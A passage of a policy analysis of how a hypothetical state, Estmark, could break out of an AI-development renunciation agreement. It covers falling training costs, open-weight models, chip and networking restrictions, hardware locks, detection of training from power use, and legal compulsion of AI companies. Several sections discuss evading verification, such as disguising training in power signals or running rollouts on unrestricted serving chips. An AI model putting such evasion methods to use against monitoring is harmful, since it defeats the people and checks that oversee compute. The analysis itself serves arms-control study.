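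Better algorithms reduce the number of operations a model needs, and cheaper chips reduce the price of each operation. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put the two together in a simple model. A developer spends *i* dollars, the hardware of the day turns the money into a compute budget *f*ₕ(*i*), and the methods of the day turn that budget into performance *p*:

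*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve every year, so a model of a given capability costs less to train, and a fixed budget buys a more capable one. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Better algorithms account for most of the decline in cost. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year and algorithms roughly threefold. Cheaper chips would help Velland, which has to buy them, but they don't change the number of operations a model takes, which is what Estmark's agreement limits.

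### Estimates of the rate

The most careful recent estimate is that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. It comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Developers drop a test once every new model passes it, so old and new models may have no tests in common. To compare them, the paper uses 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, relying on models that took both old and new tests to link the rest. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it.

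They then separated the effect of compute from the effect of methods with the equation

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* its training compute, *k* the gain in capability from extra compute, and *b* the quality of the methods. Meta trained each of its Llama families at several sizes with one recipe, so differences within a family reveal *k*, which averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

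The estimate of *k* is the weak point because it is based on three families of four models each. Two families imply a four- or fivefold decline, and the third implies a twentyfold decline. Ho and colleagues distrust the twentyfold figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is from no decline to a fiftyfold decline. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was a ninefold decline.

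Other work points to slower progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold gain each year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public recipes and public text collections of successive years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly under twofold a year. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of Estmark's limit, and left out everything developers do after pretraining. The split between data and recipes may matter more for latency than the rate, because a state can download a better public text collection without a research programme of its own.

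In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding that figure. Kaplan gives no yearly rate. Estmark's neighbours chose a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP because they believed frontier models needed at least ten times as much, but the margin may be much smaller for a developer with Anthropic's methods.

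Progress may also have sped up this year. OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. That seems quite plausible, and the improvement in OpenAI's scores on tests of ability has not sped up to the same degree. Sixfold remains a reasonable working figure, with twofold as a cautious alternative.

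### What happens to a fixed compute limit

The table applies the sixfold rate to the capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP when Estmark signs. It assumes that Estmark learns the new methods as they appear and that all its chips keep working.

| Years after signing | Compute needed (FLOP) | Run time on Estmark's 100,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents needed to finish in a month |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
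| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29 days | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5 days | 17,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 19 hours | 2,800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3 hours | 460 |

If the compute needed for the capability falls sixfold a year, it reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, which the agreement allows, after about 15 months. Estmark can then build what it renounced without breaking the compute limit, so there is no breakout to detect. This takes 3.3 years if the compute needed falls twofold a year, and just over one year if it falls ninefold. All three dates fall early in a ten-year agreement. If Kaplan's disclosure means that a frontier model took, say, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at signing, the capability comes within the limit in seven months at the sixfold rate.

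Velland gains even more. Its breakout time was 21 months, including 16 to build a data centre. Three years later it would need 460 chips, fewer than the 768 that South Korea's Motif had, and could install them in an existing building. Breakout would take about 11 months, even if recruiting staff and obtaining the chips still took six months each. Satellites would also no longer give warning, because 460 chips draw less than a megawatt and would be very hard to distinguish from a country's ordinary servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors must either monitor more and more compute over time or monitor a great deal of it from the start.

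Negotiators could instead lower the limit every year. To keep up with a sixfold annual decline, Estmark's limit would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the tenth year, which one H100 can perform in seven minutes. No inspector could enforce that limit, and the rule would have outlawed most university research long before then. The same arithmetic implies that one chip could train a model of 2026 frontier quality in little more than an hour, which is hard to believe. Every capability presumably requires some unknown minimum amount of compute, so the decline must slow eventually. But fifteen months of decline at this rate would be enough to defeat the agreement.

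### Models that anyone can download

Estmark may not have to train the model if it can download an equally good one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each open-weight model lags behind the first publicly sold proprietary model that matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model is released, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November.

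Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's own index shows an average lag of four months since January, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the secret tests are probably a better guide to what Estmark would get. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic's best internal model in November was well ahead of anything it had released.

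If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of a leader's compute needs 15 months to match the leader's present model. Publishers of open weights have caught up sooner, even if their lag is put at ten months, so either they have more than a tenth of the compute or they learn directly from the leaders' models and staff. The two sets of figures measure different things, but the comparison suggests that the sixfold rate understates how soon an old capability becomes available to others.

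A treaty could change the supply of published models more easily than it could change the algorithms. If every major developer stopped, nobody would publish anything stronger than the last release before the agreement, though nobody could recall that release. But a single capable country outside the agreement could keep the supply going. If present lags held, Estmark would then have the capability it renounced within a year, and would pay only to run it.

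### Whether only the frontier matters

One could object that this matters little, because by the time Estmark can build a 2026 model cheaply, the leaders will have something far better. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs that help test this objection. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of capability, and the performance effect lets each developer reach a higher level with the money it already spends. In their example, a large company is the first to train a model with a new capability. A smaller company and eventually an individual do the same, but by then the large company has reached a higher level.

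On Ho and colleagues' scale, the most capable models have improved by 0.55 units a year, and a developer that never increased its compute would still gain about 0.3 units a year from better methods. If Estmark trained one model a year at its limit, using the best methods available, it would fall roughly five or six months further behind the frontier each year. So the objection has some force if Estmark has renounced alone, because its neighbours would have much better models and could use them to find and repair the software flaws that an older model might exploit.

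Better models are not always a defence, however. Pilz and colleagues give the example of someone using a fairly weak model to design a toxic agent for which even a very capable model might not find a cure. Others may have more capable models than Estmark and still be unable to counter that kind of danger.

The objection fails altogether if the leaders have renounced too, because the law then stops them from advancing the frontier and others can catch up. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar effect in fields where further improvement has no value. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders in that field gain almost nothing from better methods and everyone else catches up.

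The difference is that a state can break a law. After three years of sixfold annual progress, Estmark's month-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP would achieve what 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would have achieved at signing. The run would pass the renounced level within hours and could go far beyond it by the end of the month, while the states that complied stayed where they were. The access effect therefore shortens Estmark's breakout time, the performance effect increases the capability it would have at the end, and both reduce the response window.

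### Whether the decline would continue under an agreement

The sixfold estimate covers years when companies were competing with each other and their budgets were growing rapidly. A renunciation would remove some of that competitive pressure and perhaps some of the funding.

Some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model at a time. It might save 10 per cent of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Researchers limited to small runs would miss much of this benefit, which may partly explain why Patel and Han found such slow progress at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Ho and colleagues also suspect that progress depends on scale, but lack the data to check.

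This helps Estmark's neighbours less than it seems to. They fear that a permitted run will become good enough, and researchers in Estmark can test any method at the size of a permitted run. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would mostly hold back methods whose benefits appear above that size. To slow the decline where it matters, the limit would have to be much lower, which would do serious harm to civilian AI.

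Limiting the total compute that goes into research would probably be more effective. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log everything their chips do and publish the share of compute that goes to each use. In their example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts capabilities research from 66 per cent of its compute to 20 per cent. If the rate of progress fell in proportion, the sixfold yearly gain would become about 1.7-fold, and Estmark's limit would hold for a little over four years instead of 15 months. Proportionality is assumed here only to simplify the arithmetic. Progress might well fall by less, because researchers with less compute would choose their experiments more carefully.

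Estmark's own agreement goes further and bans work on algorithmic progress. But its companies may still sell their permitted models, so they have a strong incentive to make them cheaper to train and run, and much of what they learn would also make a forbidden model cheaper. Dean and Larsen use a supplement to distinguish capabilities research from other research. They think simple logging would fail against companies determined to cheat, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Permitted models can also do research. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks progress could accelerate without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms.

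Existing discoveries would keep spreading even under a perfect ban on new research. Leading companies now publish little about their methods, but Pilz and colleagues find that the methods still reach other developers through leaks, parallel invention and employees who change jobs. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do. If so, it has methods that others have yet to learn, and the cost of a given capability would keep falling for them for some time after all discovery had stopped. Velland has more to learn from others than Estmark, whose larger company was only months behind the best.

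The cost would probably keep falling, but more slowly. If an agreement restricts research and covers all the leading states, a rate closer to twofold than sixfold seems a fair guess. If it doesn't restrict research, or excludes a leading state, there is little reason to expect much of a slowdown.

### Growth against decay

Improving methods easily outweigh the loss of chips. If Estmark loses 8 per cent of its chips a year, methods need to become only 9 per cent more efficient a year to compensate, and almost every estimate of the actual rate is far higher. If efficiency doubles each year, the 78,000 H100-equivalents left after three years would do the work of more than 600,000 at signing.

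A cheap training run still needs people who know how to do it. If Estmark's team is still together after three years of sixfold progress, it can convert the data centres and train the model in almost no time. Breakout time then falls from six months to the four that the team needs for experiments and refinement, or could fall to as little as two if the experiments have shrunk along with the run. If the team has gone and Estmark needs six months to assemble another, breakout takes eight to ten months. A stored model that halved recruitment time would reduce that to between five and seven months, roughly the same as the original six.

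Decay therefore outweighs the falling cost if the experienced people have left and nobody has preserved what they knew, and even then it adds only two to four months to the original six. Decay would also lengthen that time, very slowly, if research had stopped everywhere and the known methods had finished spreading. In the other cases, Estmark is closer to frontier AI after three years of keeping its promise than when it signed. Velland, which had no programme to decay, gets ten months closer over the same period and ends up about as close as Estmark would be if it had lost its team.

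## Whether a civilian AI industry makes latency unavoidable

Much of Estmark's latency comes from data centres that it would want anyway, because its hospitals, banks and software firms use them. If every state is in the same position, negotiators can measure latency but do little to reduce it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Frontier development uses the same chips, staff and software as ordinary AI services.
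2. No state will give up those services.
3. So every state with an AI industry stays latent.

### The case for each premise

AI companies already move chips between training models and serving them to customers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses all its machines to serve customers by day and shifts some to research and training at night, according to The Decoder. Microsoft built its Fairwater data centres for very large training jobs, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Dwarkesh Patel that it will also use them to generate data and serve models (*Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*).

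Both uses also share much of their software. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams that train models and teams that serve them often work on the same program for running a model. The staff overlap less, because keeping a finished model running for a bank doesn't teach an engineer how to train one.

The chips alone provide a good deal of latency. Suppose Estmark switched all its 100,000 H100-equivalents from serving customers to the forbidden run. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 40 per cent use, the run would take

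10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

This calculation assumes that the customers go without service for that month. They might not have to, because companies buy enough chips for the busiest moments. When Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real customer traffic on eight chips, the traffic used on average 18.9 per cent of their computing capacity. If Estmark could serve its customers with half its chips, the other half would finish the run in about two months.

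The calculation also ignores networking. Chips in a training run exchange data constantly, while chips that serve customers can work in small groups. Nadella says one Fairwater site has about five million network connections, which a company that only served models would have little reason to pay for. If poor connections between Estmark's data centres cut the usable share from 40 per cent to 10, the run would take nearly four months. Software also matters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites an assessment that AMD's MI300X chip, though faster than the H100 on paper, is less useful for large-scale training. The 29 days cover only the run, and experiments and refinement make up most of Estmark's six-month breakout time.

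The best reason to think no state will give up AI services is that they have no good substitute. When Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025, it could generate electricity in other ways. But a country without AI models would need more people to do the same work, or would have to do less of it, and its companies would compete with foreign ones that had the models.

But a state can insist on having a service without insisting on producing it at home. The argument depends on the stronger claim that no state will give up domestic production, and the history of nuclear power is evidence against that.

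### Reactors without enrichment

Thirty-one countries were operating nuclear power plants at the start of 2026, according to RenewEconomy, which cites the World Nuclear Industry Status Report. (Fuhrmann and Tkach also found that 31 countries had ever had an enrichment or reprocessing plant, but the lists differ.) Only about twelve of today's reactor states have enrichment plants: Argentina, Brazil, Britain, China, France, India, Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, though Iran has been a doubtful case since the 2025 bombing. All the reactor states that reprocess fuel are among the twelve, so about 19 countries run reactors without enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel.

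Those countries buy their fuel already enriched. Urenco, one of the main suppliers, has plants in the Netherlands, Germany and Britain. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 but still hosts Urenco's plant at Gronau. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026) puts that plant's capacity at 3.4 million separative work units a year. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400 units. Gronau could do that much work in 14 hours, if its operators were willing and able to rearrange the centrifuges. Spain has several reactors but no enrichment plant, so it could not enrich the uranium for a bomb.

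A country that buys its reactor fuel still has some latency. Friess, Kütt and colleagues state in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* that every country with a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to produce weapon-usable material. Spent fuel contains plutonium that would work even in a first-generation bomb, but the country would first have to build a plant to separate it, and inspectors would have a chance to notice. A civil nuclear industry therefore makes some latency unavoidable, but a state that also enriches or reprocesses has chosen to have much more.

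### The sensitive step in AI

The closest AI equivalent of enrichment is the large training run. It produces weights that other people can use without knowing how to train a model, much as a power company can run a reactor without knowing how to enrich uranium. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an agreement that allows monitored chips to run existing models but not to do large-scale training. Under such a rule, Estmark could keep its AI services and get its models from elsewhere.

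Civilian AI differs from civilian nuclear power in that a reactor cannot enrich uranium, but a chip that runs a model can usually help train one. A state that imports its models and runs them on its own chips could therefore switch those chips to training within a month.

Chip-making is a better match in one respect, because it needs rare, expensive factories that are hard to hide. But Estmark has no chip factory and doesn't need one to break out, since it already has the chips. Controlling chip-making limits how fast latency grows but does little about existing stocks of chips.

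Suppliers also have less leverage over model weights than over reactor fuel. A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, while a downloaded model keeps working indefinitely.

### Ways to separate civilian use from development

**Services hosted abroad.** Estmark could close its large data centres and buy AI services from companies in other countries. Even if it kept its team, its breakout time would then rise from six months to 21, the same as Velland's, because it would need 16 months to build a data centre. The host country would also have to stop its companies from renting chips to Estmark for training, or breakout could again take about six months. This arrangement would make Estmark dependent on foreign suppliers. Reactor operators can choose among suppliers in several countries and store spare fuel, but few companies offer the best models, and Estmark could not stockpile access to them.

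**Chips that train poorly.** To generate text, a chip must read the model's weights from memory over and over, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Training needs much more arithmetic. Nvidia's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's computing power but, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, performs about as well on some serving work. If Estmark had 100,000 H20s instead of H100s, it could still serve many of its customers, but the forbidden run would take about 195 days.

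The advantage shrinks if Estmark may buy as many H20s as it can afford. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of an H800, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, at 2.85 times that of an H20. For the price of 100,000 H800s, Estmark could buy 285,000 H20s and finish the run in about 69 days. An agreement would therefore have to limit total computing power as well as the type of chip. H20s would also be a poor bargain for some customers. In tests at equal cost, they were slower at tasks with a lot of text to read and faster only at tasks with long answers.

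**Limits on networking.** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between them. In large-scale training, each pod usually has a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. After every batch, the pods exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's weights. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a pod would have to send about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. A pod that only serves text needs about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

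The proposal's example is a cap of one megabit a second between pods. Developers might reduce the traffic 10,000-fold by compressing gradients and exchanging them less often. Training would still need about 100 times more bandwidth than the cap allows, so Estmark's 29-day run would take about eight years. The cap might also be too low for images and video, and loading the Llama model would take 75 days unless operators could occasionally restore full speed.

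A larger weakness is that a state leaving the agreement could reconnect its pods. The cap protects well against secret training, but it would delay an open breakout only by the time needed for rewiring. It would also become less useful as methods improved. At signing, one isolated pod of H100s would need 62 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. After three years of sixfold annual progress, the same pod, still isolated, could train an equally capable model in about three and a half months.

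**Hardware that restricts use.** *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that controls what the chip may do. This processor could block training above a set amount of computation, or shut the chip down if its licence expired. A foreign developer could also supply a model that Estmark could run privately on such chips but could not copy or modify. Of all the methods, this is the closest to importing fuel, because Estmark would have the model at home but could not use the chips for a forbidden run.

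Unlike a networking cap, a lock of this kind could also keep working after a state had expelled the inspectors. But the state would then hold the chips and have plenty of time to attack the lock. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that a state could evade the system by stockpiling ordinary chips, and all of Estmark's present chips are ordinary. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that engineers could develop one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

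Inspectors might manage without locks if they could reliably tell training from serving. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that looks for the regular rhythm training produces in a data centre's electricity use. In simulations, the method caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings, but the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs within a day. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much compute. The results are encouraging, but nobody has yet tried the method on a state determined to cheat. Detection also does not remove the capability, so its value depends on what the other parties can do in the time it gives them.

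### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

All these methods depend on training looking different from running a model, but a growing part of training consists of running one. In reinforcement learning, which developers use after pretraining, a model attempts many tasks, such as fixing a program. A grader scores these attempts, called rollouts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. The chips that produce rollouts do much the same work as chips serving customers.

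Estimates of the rollouts' share of the work vary with the task. In *ROSE* they took over 70 per cent of training time. In one test for *RollArt*, generating text took 54 per cent of the time, updating the weights took 23 per cent, and setting up the tasks took most of the rest. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that rollouts and updates usually take about equally long. For *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a model that operates computers, Alibaba used 256 chips for rollouts and 256 for training. So about half the work, and sometimes more, could run on chips that an agreement had left unrestricted because they were only good for serving models.

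Developers already divide the work this way. *RollArt* sends some rollouts to H20s and the updates to H800s. *ROSE* runs rollouts on chips that are also serving customers. With 16 to 64 such chips, it sped up training 1.3 to 3.3 times while still meeting its response-time targets. *ECHO-2* (2026) moves rollouts out of the data centre to scattered machines connected to a central trainer. An inspector who visited those machines would find them running a model, as the rules allow. Power meters might not help much either, because Kimpson and colleagues' method relies on detecting the rhythm of chips updating weights in step, which rollouts need not produce.

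Networking caps should work better, because the machines doing rollouts need the new weights after each update. If each update changes 5 per cent of a 61-gigabyte model, sending the changes at one megabit a second would take nearly seven hours, while the Qwen-CUA run made an update about every seven minutes. But Estmark could still use its serving chips to write training data under a cap, because text needs little bandwidth.

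Reinforcement learning also weakens limits on the size of a training run. The Qwen-CUA run took 61,440 chip-hours. Even at the chips' full theoretical speed, that is about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2 per cent of what Estmark's agreement allows. Estmark could download a strong model and improve it this way dozens of times without exceeding the limit, unless the agreement also counted the computation used to train the original model.

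A state can gain some capability without training, by letting a model work longer on each problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model trained below a legal threshold as capable as models trained above it, though many current techniques stop helping at some point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the distinction between training and running a model may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. That seems right for reinforcement learning, but pretraining a new model from scratch still requires a great many well-connected chips, which an agreement can restrict.

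### How much latency is chosen

The table shows how long a pretraining run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take Estmark at signing under different arrangements.

| What Estmark keeps at home | Length of the run | How it could escape the restriction |
|---|---:|---|
| 100,000 H100s with fast connections | 29 days | No restriction to escape |
| 100,000 H20s | 195 days | Obtain faster chips |
| 100,000 H100s in capped pods | About 8 years | Reconnect the pods |
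| No large data centre, with services from abroad | Impossible at home | Build a data centre in about 16 months, or rent one |

The argument is right that a state with an AI industry will keep some latency. It will have engineers who understand models, a modest number of chips and any weights it can download, and no plausible agreement would take these away. But it does not have to own 100,000 fast, well-connected chips or keep a frontier team together. Estmark's decision to keep its large data centres cuts its breakout time from 21 months to six. A state that wanted to reassure its neighbours could rely on an outside supplier instead, as some 19 countries have done for nuclear fuel, though it would have to trust that supplier more than many governments now trust American AI companies.

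The unavoidable part of latency will grow, however, as better methods reduce the number of chips needed for the forbidden training run. Once that number falls to a few hundred, almost any country with an AI industry will have enough, even if it buys most of its AI services abroad. Giving up large data centres would therefore lengthen breakout time mainly in the first year or two.

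## Private AI companies as a reserve the state can call on

The estimates of Estmark's breakout time assume that its government can use the country's 100,000 H100-equivalents and its best training team. But the data centres are privately owned, and the team works for the larger of the two AI companies. Most countries with an AI industry are in the same position, so a government with no AI programme of its own can still have latent capability if it can get what it needs from companies on its territory.

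The easiest way for a state to use this reserve is to let the companies work. If Estmark left its agreement and lifted the ban at home, its larger company would probably restart frontier training without being asked, because better models earn money. The state could also pay for the work or buy part of the company. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Pentagon already holds stakes in private firms, and that a Senate panel wants limits on the practice and a board to oversee it. If money isn't enough, a government can order a company to serve it first, force it to accept a contract, requisition its machines, or nationalize it.

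The table ranks these routes roughly from fastest to slowest. The delays are guesses for a state with functioning courts.

| Route | Delay before work starts | Chips | Weights | Staff and cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the ban | Days | Stay with their owners | Stay with the company | Willing |
| Priority order | Days to weeks | First call on existing services | None | Dutiful, for products the company already sells |
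| Purchase or part-ownership | Weeks to months | As many as the state pays for | Only if the contract includes them | Willing, on agreed terms |
| Forced contract or requisition | Weeks, or many months if courts intervene | Yes | Possibly | Reluctant, and staff may resign |
| Nationalization | Months, usually after a new law | Yes | Yes | Uncertain, and staff may resign |

The slower routes give the state more legal control, but the state could lose the team. If nationalization drove away Estmark's engineers, breakout would take 11 months instead of six, even though the state had every chip and file.

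### What American law allows

The main American law for directing private industry is the Defense Production Act of 1950, or DPA. Its central section, the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, gives the president the power to make companies put defence contracts ahead of other work and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as the president thinks necessary for national defence.

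Federal agencies routinely use the priorities power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that it would put the government ahead of other customers for a model the company already sells. The allocation power matters more for a breakout because it covers facilities, so a president could try to assign a data centre to a training run. But governments have barely used this power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how much courts would allow.

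The Act excludes contracts of employment, so an order can bind a company but cannot make an engineer work there. It is also unclear whether a company must supply something it does not already make. Current regulations normally let it refuse, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks an order to retrain a model would look much more like a demand for a new product than an order to sell an existing one on different terms. By that reasoning, an order to train a new frontier model would be even harder to defend, at least against a company that had stopped making them.

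The DPA also does not allow the government to take property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

A separate law, the U.S. Code's *Utilization of Industry*, does permit a kind of seizure. The president can order articles or materials for the armed forces from any plant able to make them, and if the owner refuses, the government can take possession of the plant and pay rent. For an order above $25 million, Congress must first have 60 days in session to object. Estmark's forbidden run would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, so an American order for a run of that size would have to wait out that period. The law also refers to goods, not services, and lawyers could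 argue at length over whether a trained model counts.

The DPA is temporary. It lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* shows that its current extension expires with a stopgap funding law on 11 December 2026. A House bill would renew the DPA for five years but allow priority orders only in a declared emergency or disaster. A committee approved the bill 41 to 0, but as of August the Senate had no matching bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That limit would make an American breakout slightly easier to see coming, because the president would have to declare an emergency before issuing priority orders.

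### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic, whose contract barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a later court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term.

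If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the DPA to make the company adapt its model to military needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Rozenshtein pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as too risky to buy from and the second as too important to do without. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the Pentagon carried out the first threat. On 6 March it ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

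Courts have since disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026) and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion made under a different law. The dissenting judge wrote that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply-chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. Morse thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,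 2026).

The dispute therefore shows what happened when a company refused, but not how compulsion would work, because the government punished Anthropic instead of compelling it. The government was able to do this because other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted its terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Estmark has only one company near the frontier, so a refusal there would hurt it much more.

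The appeals court's reasoning also suggests why a state might gain little by compelling a company to help. In the majority's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing military tasks (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A government that fears this from a voluntary supplier would have even more reason to distrust a model it had forced the supplier to build.

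But a breakout would probably be easier than the case suggests. Anthropic was willing to build frontier models but objected to two uses of them. After a renunciation collapsed, most companies would presumably be glad to start training again, so the government would only have to lift the ban. Resistance is more likely from a company that had supported the renunciation on safety grounds. If such a company received a DPA order, Rozenshtein expects it would comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and ask a judge to suspend the order, which a judge can do within days.

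### China, France and Mistral

Chinese law gives the state broader powers on paper. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organization and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The article would help the government obtain a company's weights or research records. It is a less obvious basis for ordering a company to spend months training a model, which is not intelligence work in the ordinary sense.

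The National Defence Mobilization Law of 2010 is closer to what a breakout would need. Once the state decides to mobilize, it can requisition civilian property, with compensation, and call on most working-age adults for defence service. Unlike the DPA, the law covers people as well as companies, though it describes that service as supporting military operations, dealing with war damage and keeping order. Mobilization also requires a formal national decision, which other countries would probably notice. Beijing may seldom need either law, because Chinese AI companies depend on the government's goodwill for much of their business.

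France can also requisition people. Since 2023, its Defence Code has allowed the cabinet to requisition by decree any person, company, goods or services needed to meet a serious threat to the nation, including a foreseeable one. That would cover Mistral, the Paris company that makes France's best-known AI models, and in principle its engineers. A court might still ask whether falling behind in AI counts as such a threat.

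France can also use its powers over foreign investment to keep a company like Mistral within reach of French law, though these powers cannot make the company produce anything. The economy minister can block or attach conditions to a foreign takeover in sensitive fields, including AI. Investors from other EU countries are screened only when they take control, so ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, could become Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025 with about 11 per cent without being screened. Under EU rules the European Commission may give an opinion on a foreign investment, but the member state decides.

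Mistral also shows that a company's models can be easier for a state to obtain than the computers used to train them. The French state needs no legal power to obtain the weights of many Mistral models, because the company has published them. But in 2024 Mistral agreed to train models on Microsoft's computers, and a French decree could not requisition a Microsoft data centre in another country.

### How large a national project could be

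In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated for Epoch AI that a US national project pooling companies' resources could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That run would be some 500 times larger than the largest known then, and about two years ahead of the existing trend.

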